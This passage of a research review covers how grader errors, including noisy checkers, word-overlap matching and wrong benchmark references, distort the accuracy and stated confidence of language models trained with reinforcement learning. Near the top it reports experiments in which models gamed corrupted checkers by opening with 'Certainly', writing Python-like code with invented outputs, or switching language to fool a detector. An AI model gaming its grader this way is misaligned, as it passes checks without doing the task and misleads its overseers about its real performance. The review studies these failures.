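| Random, 50% of correct answers rejected | 84.1% | 80.0% | 0.42 |
| Correct answers with formula code rejected | 85.2% | 93.0% | 0.85 |
| Near misses within 10% accepted | 69.2% | 54.3% | about 1 |
| "Certainly" accepted | 64.3% | 54.3% | about 1 |
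| "python" accepted | 0.6% | 2.0% | about 1 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed training. The main exception was OLMo trained with half of its correct answers rejected, which was still 13.5 points behind the clean run after 500 steps. The models avoided the systematic false negatives by changing how they wrote. They improved even under the rule against English, where the checker at first rejected almost every correct answer. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

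Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted near misses, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the same reward, so the model had little to learn from and its accuracy plateaued. Accuracy also plateaued when "Certainly" was rewarded, and the model opened its outputs with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Rewarding "python" made accuracy collapse to 0.6%, below the 20.6% that Qwen scored before training. The model had learned to write Python-like code, invent an output for it, and give the invented number as its answer.

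Egashira and colleagues found the same outcomes with three random seeds and with the larger OLMo3-32B, and similar trends with two other training algorithms. In all of these runs, they measured accuracy on one arithmetic task with hand-made triggers.

The calculated column shows that such results reveal little about confidence. Qwen's accuracy differs by only two points between the two rows with 50% random errors, but the confidence that the reward favours is 0.91 in one and 0.42 in the other. After training with "python", the reward would favour confidence close to 1 for answers that are almost always wrong. The corrupted checker would accept these answers, so an ECE based on its labels would be close to 0.

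The format errors look harmless in the table because the model could change its outputs to avoid them. *Rewarding Doubt* holds the answers fixed during confidence training, so a correct answer with the forbidden formula code would have s = 0, and the reward would train the model to give it no confidence. An error that joint training can avoid could therefore do serious damage when only the confidence is trained.

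### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

An error rate measured before training is an average over the untrained model's outputs. Training changes those outputs, so the error rate changes too. The rule against English began with a false negative rate close to 1 but only delayed learning. Training could still collapse when the false positive rate was very low at the start.

In the clearest comparison, which used near misses, Egashira and colleagues halved the interval of accepted wrong answers, keeping only those above the true value or only those below it. The grader then accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but accuracy ended up lower than with the full interval, especially for OLMo. A probable reason is that one-sided acceptance pushes the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate the result.

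For keywords, two properties of the trigger mattered: how often the untrained model produces it, and whether outputs that contain it tend to be correct. Egashira and colleagues measured the second property by calculating each output's advantage with the intact checker and averaging it over the outputs with the trigger. They call this average the conditional advantage, and it is positive if outputs with the trigger are better than the others in their group.

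They then trained OLMo with many three-word phrases as triggers. "Reason step by" occurred in 12.8% of the initial outputs and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat the prompt, and real accuracy fell to about 2%. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but occurred in only 5.9% of outputs. The phrase disappeared during training, and accuracy reached 89%. "To the result" was common and had a positive conditional advantage of 0.27. The model used it in sound calculations, and accuracy levelled off at 68%.

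The trigger's reliability mattered too. When the checker accepted "python" outputs only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the model no longer exploited the error. A correct answer always earned the full reward, so once the model could do the arithmetic, answering correctly earned more on average than using a trigger that worked half the time.

Egashira and colleagues also tried using the intact checker at intervals. Using it in one step out of ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it in every second step. In most cases the model still learned the trigger, but combined it with correct reasoning. This repair works less well for confidence. If the corrupted checker accepts everything in nine steps out of ten, the average label is 0.9 + 0.1p, where p is the probability that the answer is correct, so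 the best stated confidence never falls below 0.9.

Grader errors that nobody planted may be harder to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a much larger set of automatically generated tests. The original tests accept the same wrong programs every time. They inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out tasks was only 0.20 points lower than with the larger set. The share of false positives did not grow over 400 steps.

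That is reassuring for accuracy but less so for confidence, because the errors were concentrated in particular tasks, where a model could learn to expect acceptance. The share of false positives was 43.8 points higher on tasks that a check before training had flagged than on the others. Real correctness would be overstated by less than that, because only about half of the false positives that Zhang audited were wrong programs.

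### Probabilities learned from corrupted labels

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured confidence directly. Their decision encoder, Laya, reads a message and a question with named options, such as which department should handle a ticket. It returns a probability for each option without writing any text. They fine-tuned it on 2,818 examples labelled by a language model, after replacing some of the labels, and tested it on 1,065 examples with unaltered labels. In most noisy runs, they replaced the label with another option chosen at random. In one run, they always used the option that models trained on the original labels most often confused with the right one.

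These labels name an option rather than marking an answer right or wrong, but the formula still applies if we count a choice as accepted when it matches the label. Suppose there are k options and a share ε of the labels is replaced at random. A correct choice then fails to match with probability ε, and a wrong choice matches with probability ε/(k − 1). The table compares the resulting average of s with the model's confidence in its chosen option. The calculation uses the shares of labels actually replaced, which were slightly below the nominal ones. For random replacement, the ranges cover 3 to 12 options, and for replacement with confusable options, they cover every possible overlap with the model's mistakes.

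| Replaced labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Average s (calculated) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 points | 87% | 7.0% |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 points | 79% | 6.4% |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 points | 68–69% | 13.1% |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 points | 48–52% | 24.4% |
| 20%, confusable | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 points | 64–68% | 8.9% |

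Confidence fell roughly as the formula predicts. It stayed somewhat above the calculated value in every noisy run, as it did in the clean runs, so the model probably kept some of its original overconfidence. With 10% random replacement, accuracy did not detectably fall, but the gap between confidence and accuracy moved by 11 points. ECE improved slightly because the label errors turned overconfidence into a smaller underconfidence.

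Khan and Misri trained four clean models but only one for each type of noise, so differences of a few points between the noisy runs may be due to chance. They also adjusted the final probabilities by temperature scaling, fitted on a held-out part of the same corrupted data. Penso's chest X-ray experiment showed that this step alone can pull confidence towards faulty labels, and no run separates the effect of this scaling from what the network learned in training. The training was also supervised, with no reward and no stated confidence.

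*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) found a similar effect with natural errors, in photographs that several people had labelled. Recalibrating an image classifier to the average human response lowered ECE measured against those responses but raised it against the reference labels.

For reinforcement learning, the closest evidence on confidence is still Bereket and Leskovec's simulation of random outcomes. Two other algorithms they tested, PPO and RLOO, also avoided the drift to the extremes, with an ECE of at most 0.008. Confidence trained with reinforcement learning can therefore match the rate of a random label, at least in a minimal model.

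### Thresholds chosen with corrupted labels

Conformal methods leave the confidence score unchanged and use labelled examples to choose a threshold. They show the answers on the confident side of the threshold and withhold the rest, so that the error rate among the shown answers stays below a target. Corrupted labels can move the threshold but not the score, so these experiments are about using confidence scores rather than training them.

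In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) applied such a method to LLM judges that pick the better of two responses. They aimed for an error rate of at most 10%, flipped up to 20% of the labels used to choose the threshold, and kept the test labels clean. With 5% of the labels flipped, the real error rate fell from about 10% to between 4.6% and 5.6% across four judges and three benchmarks. The judges also gave verdicts on fewer comparisons. For Llama-3.1-70B on RewardBench, the share with a verdict fell from 93% to 65%, and to 14% with 10% of the labels flipped.

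The formula for s accounts for these figures. If a share ε of the labels flips at random, a true error rate e looks like

ε + (1 − 2ε)e.

With ε = 0.05, the true error rate must be at most 5.6% to keep the apparent rate at 10%, and 5.6% is the top of the range that Badshah and colleagues observed. With ε = 0.10, only a set of answers with no errors would meet the target. The method could then accept answers only when the flips in its sample happened to make the apparent error rate lower than expected, which explains why so few answers were left.

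*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) reports the same pattern for a vision-language model that described images, with a threshold to filter out doubtful claims. When 15% of the labels were flipped, the method withheld 77% of descriptions entirely, up from 25%, and the share of false claims fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that flipping 10% of the labels cut the share of ARC Challenge science questions answered from 84.9% to 8.5%.

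Random flips make these systems cautious because most answers above the threshold are correct, so flipping labels creates many apparent errors and hides only a few real ones. Atabuzzaman and colleagues warn that systematic bias in the labels could make the threshold too permissive, but the formula shows that one-sided random errors are enough to do so. If a grader accepts half the wrong answers and never rejects a correct one, a true error rate of 20% looks like 10%. At a true rate of 10%, the apparent rate is too low whenever ρ+ is more than nine times ρ−. An LLM judge that rarely rejects anything could easily meet that condition.

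### What a direct test would have to settle

The arithmetic task of Egashira and colleagues would suit the missing experiment well. One could train a model on it with RLCR and a corrupted checker, then compare the model's stated confidence with the intact checker's grades. The outcome is fairly predictable for random errors. Damani and colleagues proved that the best confidence is s, reinforcement learning reached the corresponding target in Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, and Laya's confidence moved by about the expected amount. If the checker rejected 20% of correct answers at random, stated confidence should rarely exceed 0.8.

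The effect of systematic errors on stated confidence depends largely on how hard the errors are to recognise. Once a checker accepts everything the model writes, the model only needs to state a confidence near 1 every time. If a checker instead accepts some wrong answers because of a subtle feature, the model would have to connect that feature with acceptance. None of these experiments measured whether the model's stated confidence reflects that connection.

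The accuracy experiments also don't show whether RLCR would speed up or slow down a collapse like the one with "python". Suppose the checker accepts 20% of ordinary responses, roughly as it did at the start of training, and all keyword responses. A correctness reward favours the keyword by 0.8. RLCR favours it by 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 if the model states the best confidence for each kind of response, so the confidence term offers no protection. But the speed of the collapse could still differ, because an untrained model does not state those confidences and RLCR leaves out DAPO's division by the standard deviation.

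## String matching and word overlap

Even without injected noise, graders that compare text make mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers. In the survey by Gupta and Joshi, rule-based mathematics checkers have a precision of at least 0.99, so an answer they accept is almost always right. Their average recall, the share of correct answers they accept, is only 0.86 to 0.93. Recall equals 1 − ρ−, which is also the acceptance probability s when an answer is certain to be right (p = 1). On such answers, a fully trained model would therefore state an average confidence equal to the grader's recall.

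### How correct answers fail to match

The three examples in this table come from *The Illusion of Progress*, a study of how researchers evaluate detectors of false answers. The F1 values are calculated by counting the matching words.

| Reference answer | Model's answer | Really correct? | Exact match | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | Yes | Rejects | 0.15 |
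| Relief | Elevation | Yes | Rejects | 0 |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | No | Rejects | 0.50 |

In the first row, only one of the answer's 12 words occurs in the reference, so F1 is low although the date is right. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) treats "elevation" and "relief" as equivalent names for something a topographic map shows, but they share no words. The third answer is wrong and still has an F1 of 0.50. Bani-Harouni and colleagues require a score above 0.5, which would narrowly reject it, but a threshold of 0.3, which is also common, would accept it. One more shared word, as in "23 TV episodes" and "24 TV episodes", raises F1 to 0.67, and both thresholds would then accept the wrong number.

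The effect of length is easy to calculate. Suppose an answer of n words contains the whole reference answer, which has r words. All of the reference matches, but only r/n of the answer does, which gives

F1 = 2r/(n + r).

If an answer of n words contains all r words of the reference, its F1 score is 2r/(n + r), which exceeds one half only if n is less than 3r. With "1813" as the reference, "In 1813" passes and "It was 1813" fails. A threshold of 0.3 allows answers of up to five words for a one-word reference. Taking the best F1 over several accepted answers, as *Rewarding Doubt* does, helps with alternative names but not with full sentences.

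Mathematics checkers parse expressions, so they can recognise many equivalent forms, but they miss others. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about the diagonals of a polygon whose reference answer is a binomial coefficient, "n choose 4". The checker rejected the model's answer, n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, which is the same quantity. In another question, the reference answer was π/4 and the model gave 45°. These are equal only because the question asks for an angle, and the checker compares the two expressions without using the question.

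### How often mathematics checkers reject correct answers

Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets used for reinforcement learning, generated responses with several language models, and had GPT-4o decide whether each response matched the reference answer. They compared GPT-4o's labels with those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. The table gives the recall of three widely used checkers on responses from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The Hugging Face checker is math-verify, which RLCR uses for mathematics.

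| Dataset | Verl checker | Qwen-Math checker | Hugging Face checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

These figures, measured on a fixed set of answers, also show what confidence a reward based on each grader would favour. A model trained with math-verify on the general-science questions would learn to state an average confidence of 0.47 for answers it knows for certain. Gupta and Joshi found that a rule-based grader did similarly poorly on general questions, with an AUROC of 0.61 against human labels. This corresponds to a J of 0.22, since the AUROC of a yes-or-no grader equals (1 + J)/2.

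All three checkers had a precision of 0.98 or higher, but ρ+ is a fraction of the wrong answers, so it also depends on what share of the answers are wrong. On Skywork-OR1, the Hugging Face checker had a precision of 0.988 and a recall of 0.877. With these values, ρ+ would be about 1% if half of the answers were correct and nearly 10% if 90% were correct.

Recall also falls as the model gets stronger. It averaged 0.92 for the two DeepSeek-R1 models in the study, lower than for the weaker models, because only a strong model solves the questions whose answers have complicated forms. Confidence training could therefore teach a model to state less confidence in its correct solutions as it learns to solve harder problems.

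Grader error had a moderate effect on training for accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with the Hugging Face checker as the grader and reached an average of 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. Training with a grader that had fewer false negatives raised the average to 57.3%.

#### The TinyV audit

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined rejected answers on a much larger scale. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each and graded the responses with Prime Verifier, another rule-based checker. It rejected 226,000 responses that had the required format. Two language models then reviewed these, and Xu and colleagues counted a rejection as a false negative only if both judged the response correct. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejections, or 38.5%, were false negatives. A manual review of 200 of these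 cases found one mistake.

*TinyV* found that 38.5% of Prime Verifier's rejections were wrong, though its summary describes the result as false negatives in over 38% of model-generated responses. The false negative rate ρ− is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects, which must be much lower. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make a million responses. If Prime Verifier correctly accepted every response it didn't reject, ρ− would be 87,000 wrongly rejected answers out of 861,000 correct ones, or about 10%. It would be somewhat higher if many responses failed the format check. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar rate, 10.4%, for a rule-based checker on MATH-500.

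The grading errors that Xu and colleagues found were far from uniform. A uniform error rate of 10% would be a mild problem for confidence, since it would only multiply every stated confidence by 0.9. In problems from one Chinese school collection, however, more than half of the rejections were wrong. The most common cause was ordinary language in the model's answer or the reference answer, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. These errors are largely systematic, because a model can detect whether its own answer contains words or an interval.

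#### The same checker with different settings

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured false negatives without labelling any answers. She rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that keep their mathematical value, for example by adding a full stop after a fraction, so any rejection of a rewritten answer is a false negative.

In tests, the four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were designed to handle. The program math-verify accepted 79.9% in its default setting, which looks for expressions in the typesetting language LaTeX, and 53.8% when set to look for plain expressions. The two settings gave different results for 49.9% of the rewrites. In the default setting, 93.0% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, and a full stop at the end was enough to change the result.

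No model wrote the rewrites, so these percentages are not error rates on real answers. For example, training prompts often ask for the final answer in a marked box, and a model may seldom put a full stop inside it. But the results show that knowing which checker was used is not enough to tell what a stated confidence means. Two teams could train the same model on the same questions with math-verify and teach it quite different confidences because one setting differed.

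Xin also found that one checker wrongly accepts answers that are off by one when the numbers are large. It accepts numerical answers within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. It accepted all 206 off-by-one answers where the reference was 10,000 or more, and none of the 1,081 where the reference was smaller. A confidence reward based on this checker would teach a model to estimate the probability of being exactly right for small whole numbers but approximately right for large ones.

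#### Keeping only questions that are easy to grade

Trainers can avoid many of these errors by using only questions with numerical answers, as Damani and colleagues did in their mathematics training. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) supports this for accuracy training. In its experiments, the choice between a rule-based checker and a language model as grader mattered more for answers that are hard to check than for plain numbers.

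Restricting training to easily graded questions can lower accuracy on harder-to-grade ones. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 easily graded questions and, separately, on 5,000 questions known to cause false negatives, with Prime Verifier as the grader in both cases. On a test set of hard-to-grade questions, the first model scored 53.0% and the second 58.6%, so practising on hard-to-grade questions helped more than having clean labels. The same may not hold for confidence training, where wrong labels change the target, but a model trained only on numerical answers would get no practice in judging other kinds of answer.

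### Length in the grader and in the confidence score

Many evaluations of confidence use ROUGE-L, an overlap measure designed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and the reference, even if other words come in between. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. The F1 version combines the two, so it falls as the answer gets longer, just as word-overlap F1 does.

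Some confidence scores also fall with length. The best-known example is sequence probability, the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote. If each word has a probability of 0.9, a three-word answer gets 0.73 and a ten-word answer gets 0.35, whether or not the answers are correct.

Evaluating such a score with such a grader can make a useless score look good. Suppose half of a model's answers are short and half are long, and 60% of each kind are correct. The grader accepts every correct short answer, only a fifth of the correct long ones, and no wrong answers. A score that gives high confidence to short answers and low confidence to long ones contains no information about correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. Under this grader's labels, its AUROC is 0.76, because 83% of the accepted answers are short but only 31% of the rejected ones are. A score that favoured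 long answers would have an AUROC of 0.24 under the same labels.

#### Seven graders compared

Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect in existing evaluation methods. They tested eight confidence methods on four models of about seven billion parameters each, using four question-answering datasets, and changed only the grader. The seven graders included ROUGE and other word-overlap measures, measures that compare numerical representations of the answer and the reference, and two kinds of language-model judge. The models had to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence", so their answers were often longer than the reference.

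The ranking of the confidence methods changed with the grader. Santilli and colleagues used answer length, in words or characters, as a baseline measure of uncertainty. It was competitive with the other methods under most overlap and similarity measures but came last under the LLM judges. Sequence probability also looked much better under some graders than others.

Researchers had four annotators judge each of 450 answers to find out which graders to trust. The LLM judges agreed best with the annotators, followed by ROUGE-L recall when only a perfect score counted as correct. ROUGE-L F1 gave higher scores to shorter answers, even among answers that all annotators had labelled the same way. The annotators compared each answer with the reference and ignored their own knowledge, so their labels can show how well the graders match answers to references, but not whether the references are true.

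The threshold was another source of error. Earlier evaluations had used values from 0.1 to 1.0 for the F1 measures, and Santilli and colleagues found that agreement with humans depended strongly on the threshold. The best value differed between datasets and shifted with typical answer length. A badly chosen one gave almost every answer the same label. The 0.5 threshold in *Rewarding Doubt* may therefore suit one model's style of answering but not another's.

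#### How large the effect can be

*The Illusion of Progress* compares two graders, ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.3 and GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge, on answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Among the established confidence methods tested, the largest difference in AUROC between the graders was for perplexity, a score based on the average probability of the words in an answer. For Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches, perplexity's AUROC was 0.852 under ROUGE and 0.584 under the judge.

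The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9%, which is the difference of 0.268 divided by the lower value. Relative to the higher value, the drop is 31%. Neither percentage accounts for the 0.5 that random guessing would score. Perplexity's score fell from 0.352 above chance to 0.084 above chance, a loss of about three quarters of its apparent usefulness.

The next table shows more results from the same model and dataset. Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, and Eigenscore measures how consistent they are in the model's internal representations.

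| Score | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Under ROUGE, counting words beat every published method in the comparison. Semantic entropy, the best score under the judge, came last of these four. The effect varied with the model. For Llama on the same questions, perplexity had nearly the same AUROC under ROUGE (0.709) as under the judge (0.700), while length-normalized entropy had a lower one under ROUGE (0.521) than under the judge (0.605). A biased grader can therefore understate how informative a score is as well as overstate it.

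Length was still somewhat informative, however. Its AUROC under the judge was 0.634, higher than perplexity's, and wrong answers tended to be longer in this study. Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked at the bottom with judge labels, so its value probably depends on the model and the prompt. A confidence score may therefore reasonably take some account of length, but ROUGE greatly overstates how well length predicts correctness.

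Without examples in the prompt, Mistral got 39.0% of NQ-Open questions right according to the judge and 7.8% according to ROUGE. ROUGE can therefore have accepted at most a fifth of the answers the judge considered correct, so ρ− is at least 80% if the judge is right. Adding five questions with short answers to the prompt taught the model the expected format but no new facts. Accuracy rose to 20.9% under ROUGE but fell to 35.8% under the judge.

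A human check in the same paper supports the judge. Three annotators labelled 200 of Mistral's answers, and only 40% of those that ROUGE rejected were actually wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge rejected. This doesn't give an ordinary error rate for ROUGE, because the researchers chose the sample to include many answers on which the two graders disagreed, which makes ROUGE look worse than it would on a random sample. The graders must still have agreed on some answers, since both caught 95.7% of the wrong ones, which would be impossible if they had always disagreed.

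These results concern the evaluation of confidence scores, but they also roughly indicate the label errors in *Rewarding Doubt*, which trained a similar Llama model on TriviaQA. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA without examples in the prompt was 58.8% under ROUGE and 71.1% under the judge. With examples, it was 63.7% and 69.4%. If the judge is correct, ρ− is at least 17% without examples and at least 8% with them. *Rewarding Doubt* uses a slightly different overlap rule with a higher threshold, so its ρ− could lie outside this range.

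### What a model would learn from such labels

None of this directly shows what happens to trained confidence. Santilli and colleagues came closest, because two of their eight confidence methods were probes, small classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer is correct. One probe was trained on an LLM judge's verdicts and the other on ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 0.5. Recall, unlike F1, does not fall when an answer gets longer, so neither probe was trained on labels that penalize length. The consequences below are inferred from the reward formulas.

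If training holds the answer fixed, as in *Rewarding Doubt*, a model would learn to state low confidence in long correct answers. The sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* has an F1 of 0.15, so its label is 0 even if the model is sure of the date. The model cannot see the reference answer, but it could easily learn that questions about dates have one-word references. The best confidence to state is then close to 0 for the full sentence and close to 1 for "1813". A user who prefers full sentences would get the right date with a stated confidence near 0. The same applies to mathematical answers in an unusual notation if a checker supplies the labels.

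RLCR also trains the answer, so the model could avoid many of these errors by writing short answers in the usual form, much as the models in the arithmetic experiments switched languages to pass their checker. It would still be uncertain about the wording of the reference. Suppose a model is 95% sure that an actor was American, and that when this is true, the reference answer is "American" 70% of the time and "United States" or something else otherwise. Under exact match, the best confidence for "American" is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. The wording of a yes-or-no reference doesn't vary in this way, so a yes-or-no answer with a true probability of 0.75 keeps a confidence of 0.75. The user would see a lower confidence for the nationality than for the yes-or-no answer, although the nationality is far more likely to be right.

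Some false negatives that have no effect in accuracy training would still affect confidence. Xu and colleagues found that, early in training on difficult questions, Prime Verifier rejected all eight responses for 50% of the questions, while the language-model reviewers found no correct response for only 35%. So for 15% of the questions, every response got a reward of 0 although at least one was right. Under GRPO with a correctness reward, the model learns nothing from such a group. Under RLCR, each response earns −q², where q is its stated confidence, so less confident responses earn more than the group average. The update then teaches the model to be less confident on a question it can sometimes answer. Gupta and Joshi report that checker failures tend to occur together within a group of responses, which would make such cases more common than if errors were independent, though they note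 that shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

Overlap rules can also produce false positives. Santilli and colleagues point out that ROUGE-L recall accepts an answer that lists several wrong candidates along with the right one. The F1 rule has the same problem to a lesser degree. If the reference is "1813", the answer "1812, 1813" has an F1 of 0.67 and passes the 0.5 threshold. Suppose a model gives the two years probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5. If RLCR used this grader, the model's expected reward would be at most 0.5², or 0.25, for stating the more likely year alone, and at most 0.9², or 0.81, for listing both. The model would learn to give both years with a confidence of 0.9, even though at least one of them is always wrong. Exact match does not have this weakness, and neither does training on fixed answers.

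After training on exact match, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, which fits the prediction that exact match makes a model too cautious. If the model got about 91% of the questions right, as the correctness-trained model did, overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of this error, and the rest must be underconfidence. But the paragraphs missing from its training questions could also have made it cautious on unfamiliar material, and its ECE on TriviaQA was low. Training the same model on the same questions with a more lenient grader would separate the two explanations.

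## Reference answers that are themselves wrong

A grader can compare two answers perfectly and still give the wrong label if the reference is wrong, outdated or incomplete. One TriviaQA reference credits the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but he won eight. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports this error, which was noticed when a matching rule rejected a model's answer of "eight". "Taipei 101" was the correct answer to a question about the world's tallest building until the Burj Khalifa opened in 2010. A mathematics reference may give only one of an equation's two solutions. Better matching would not help in any of these cases, and an LLM judge would have to overrule the reference to give the right label.

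Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 99% confidence and 10 of them are wrong, so its confidence is exactly right. If 5% of the references are wrong, the grader compares about 50 of the 990 correct answers with a wrong reference and rejects them. It also rejects the 10 wrong answers, unless a reference contains the same mistake. About 60 answers therefore count as wrong, and training on this reward lowers the stated confidence to about 94%. In the earlier notation, ρ− is 0.05 and s is 0.95 × 0.99.

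With this five-point drop in confidence, a user would expect six errors in 100 answers instead of one. At this level of confidence, five of every six answers that the reward penalizes are correct. At 60% confidence, the same references would add only three false rejections to 40 real errors in 100 answers. Wrong references therefore distort confidence most on subjects where the model is most accurate.

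Bad references also do uneven damage if they cluster. Suppose they all fall in a single topic that makes up one fifth of the questions. A quarter of that topic's references are then bad, so the best confidence to state is 0.74 there and 0.99 elsewhere, even though the model is equally reliable in both.

### Audits of question sets

Several audits cover question sets that researchers use to test confidence. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* presents a set of short factual questions and uses it to measure calibration, and Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on it. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google produced a cleaned version, *SimpleQA Verified*. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented a set of expert-level questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) and asked models for a confidence with each answer. FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, audited HLE's biology and chemistry questions,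 as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading*. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then checked all 2,500 HLE questions in *HLE-Verified*. The best-known audit of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, is *Are We Done with MMLU?* by Gema and colleagues (2025).

The table also includes BIRD, a set of questions that a model answers by writing database queries. Zhu and Kang audited part of it for *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

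| Question set | Who checked it and how | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 100 questions | Meyer and colleagues read every answer that a matching rule had rejected | At least one wrong reference and one disputed question |
| SimpleQA, 1,218 questions | Haas and colleagues compared the sources, with help from models that can search the web | 145 questions removed (12%) |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis | About 29% wrong or misleading |
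| HLE, all 2,500 questions | Two outside teams of experts and a panel at Alibaba, with models' answers as extra evidence | 27% passed, 46% revised, 28% undecided |
| MMLU, 5,700 questions | Gema and colleagues re-annotated them by hand | About 6.5% with an error |
| BIRD, 600 questions | One author corrected each question and another verified the correction | 62% with an error |

These shares are not directly comparable. Haas and colleagues removed questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources disagreed, so some of the removed reference answers may have been correct. They also corrected some reference answers without counting them. FutureHouse looked for answers that published research contradicts. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind HLE, later did its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%.

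The 46% for HLE includes questions whose only fault was in the worked solution, which graders don't use. The accuracy gains that Zhai and colleagues report give a better estimate. For most models, the gain on the whole exam is about 26% of the gain on questions with a revised problem or answer. This suggests that about a quarter of the questions had a fault that could affect grading.

The errors cluster by subject. Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions they analysed, far above the average for the exam. A model can easily recognise a virology question, so a confidence reward could train it to report too little confidence in its answers about viruses in particular.

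Incomplete references are easier to repair. SimpleQA originally required numbers to match to the last significant figure. Haas and colleagues replaced such references with acceptable ranges. For the longitude of Lilongwe, for instance, they accept anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 degrees. On the same 1,073 questions, this change alone raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4. (The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those attempted.)

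Training data has similar errors. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, are wrong. They also report errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which marks individual steps of mathematical reasoning as right or wrong.

### Why difficult questions collect bad references

Phan and colleagues accepted a question for HLE only if leading models had failed it. This is a sensible way to find hard questions, but it also selects for questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose 5% of the candidate questions have a wrong reference and the model answers 80% of all questions correctly. The model then fails 19% of the candidates through its own mistakes and another 5% because the reference is wrong, so 21% of the failed questions have a wrong reference. If the model answers 95% correctly, the share rises to 51%.

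*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found this effect in image recognition. On images selected because models had failed them, 36 other models were 22% accurate, and 48% of their apparent errors were on images with wrong labels. On images with verified labels, the same models were 44% accurate. Haas and colleagues also favoured questions that leading models got wrong, so their 12% may overstate the problem in SimpleQA as a whole. Trainers who use a confidence reward and keep only the questions that a strong model fails would also risk selecting for wrong reference answers.

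Correcting references by trusting the majority answer of several models is unsafe. In cybersecurity question sets, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged each question where at least half of the models chose the same answer against the reference. A language model with access to authoritative sources then checked flagged questions and confirmed a wrong reference in only 23.8% of cases. Repeated answers from one model can also be wrong together. On TriviaQA, Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers to each question, and for four of one model's nine real errors, all three repeated the mistake.

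### Calibration on corrected references

Zhai and colleagues measured calibration before and after their corrections. Their calibration error resembles ECE on a scale from 0 to 100, but it squares the gaps before averaging, so large gaps count more. The columns for revised questions cover only questions whose problem or answer changed.

| Model | Calibration error, all questions | Accuracy, revised questions | Calibration error, revised questions |
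|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 → 36 | 14% → 52% | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 → 32 | 20% → 50% | 59 → 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 → 49 | 19% → 49% | 74 → 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56 → 46 | 8% → 47% | 70 → 28 |

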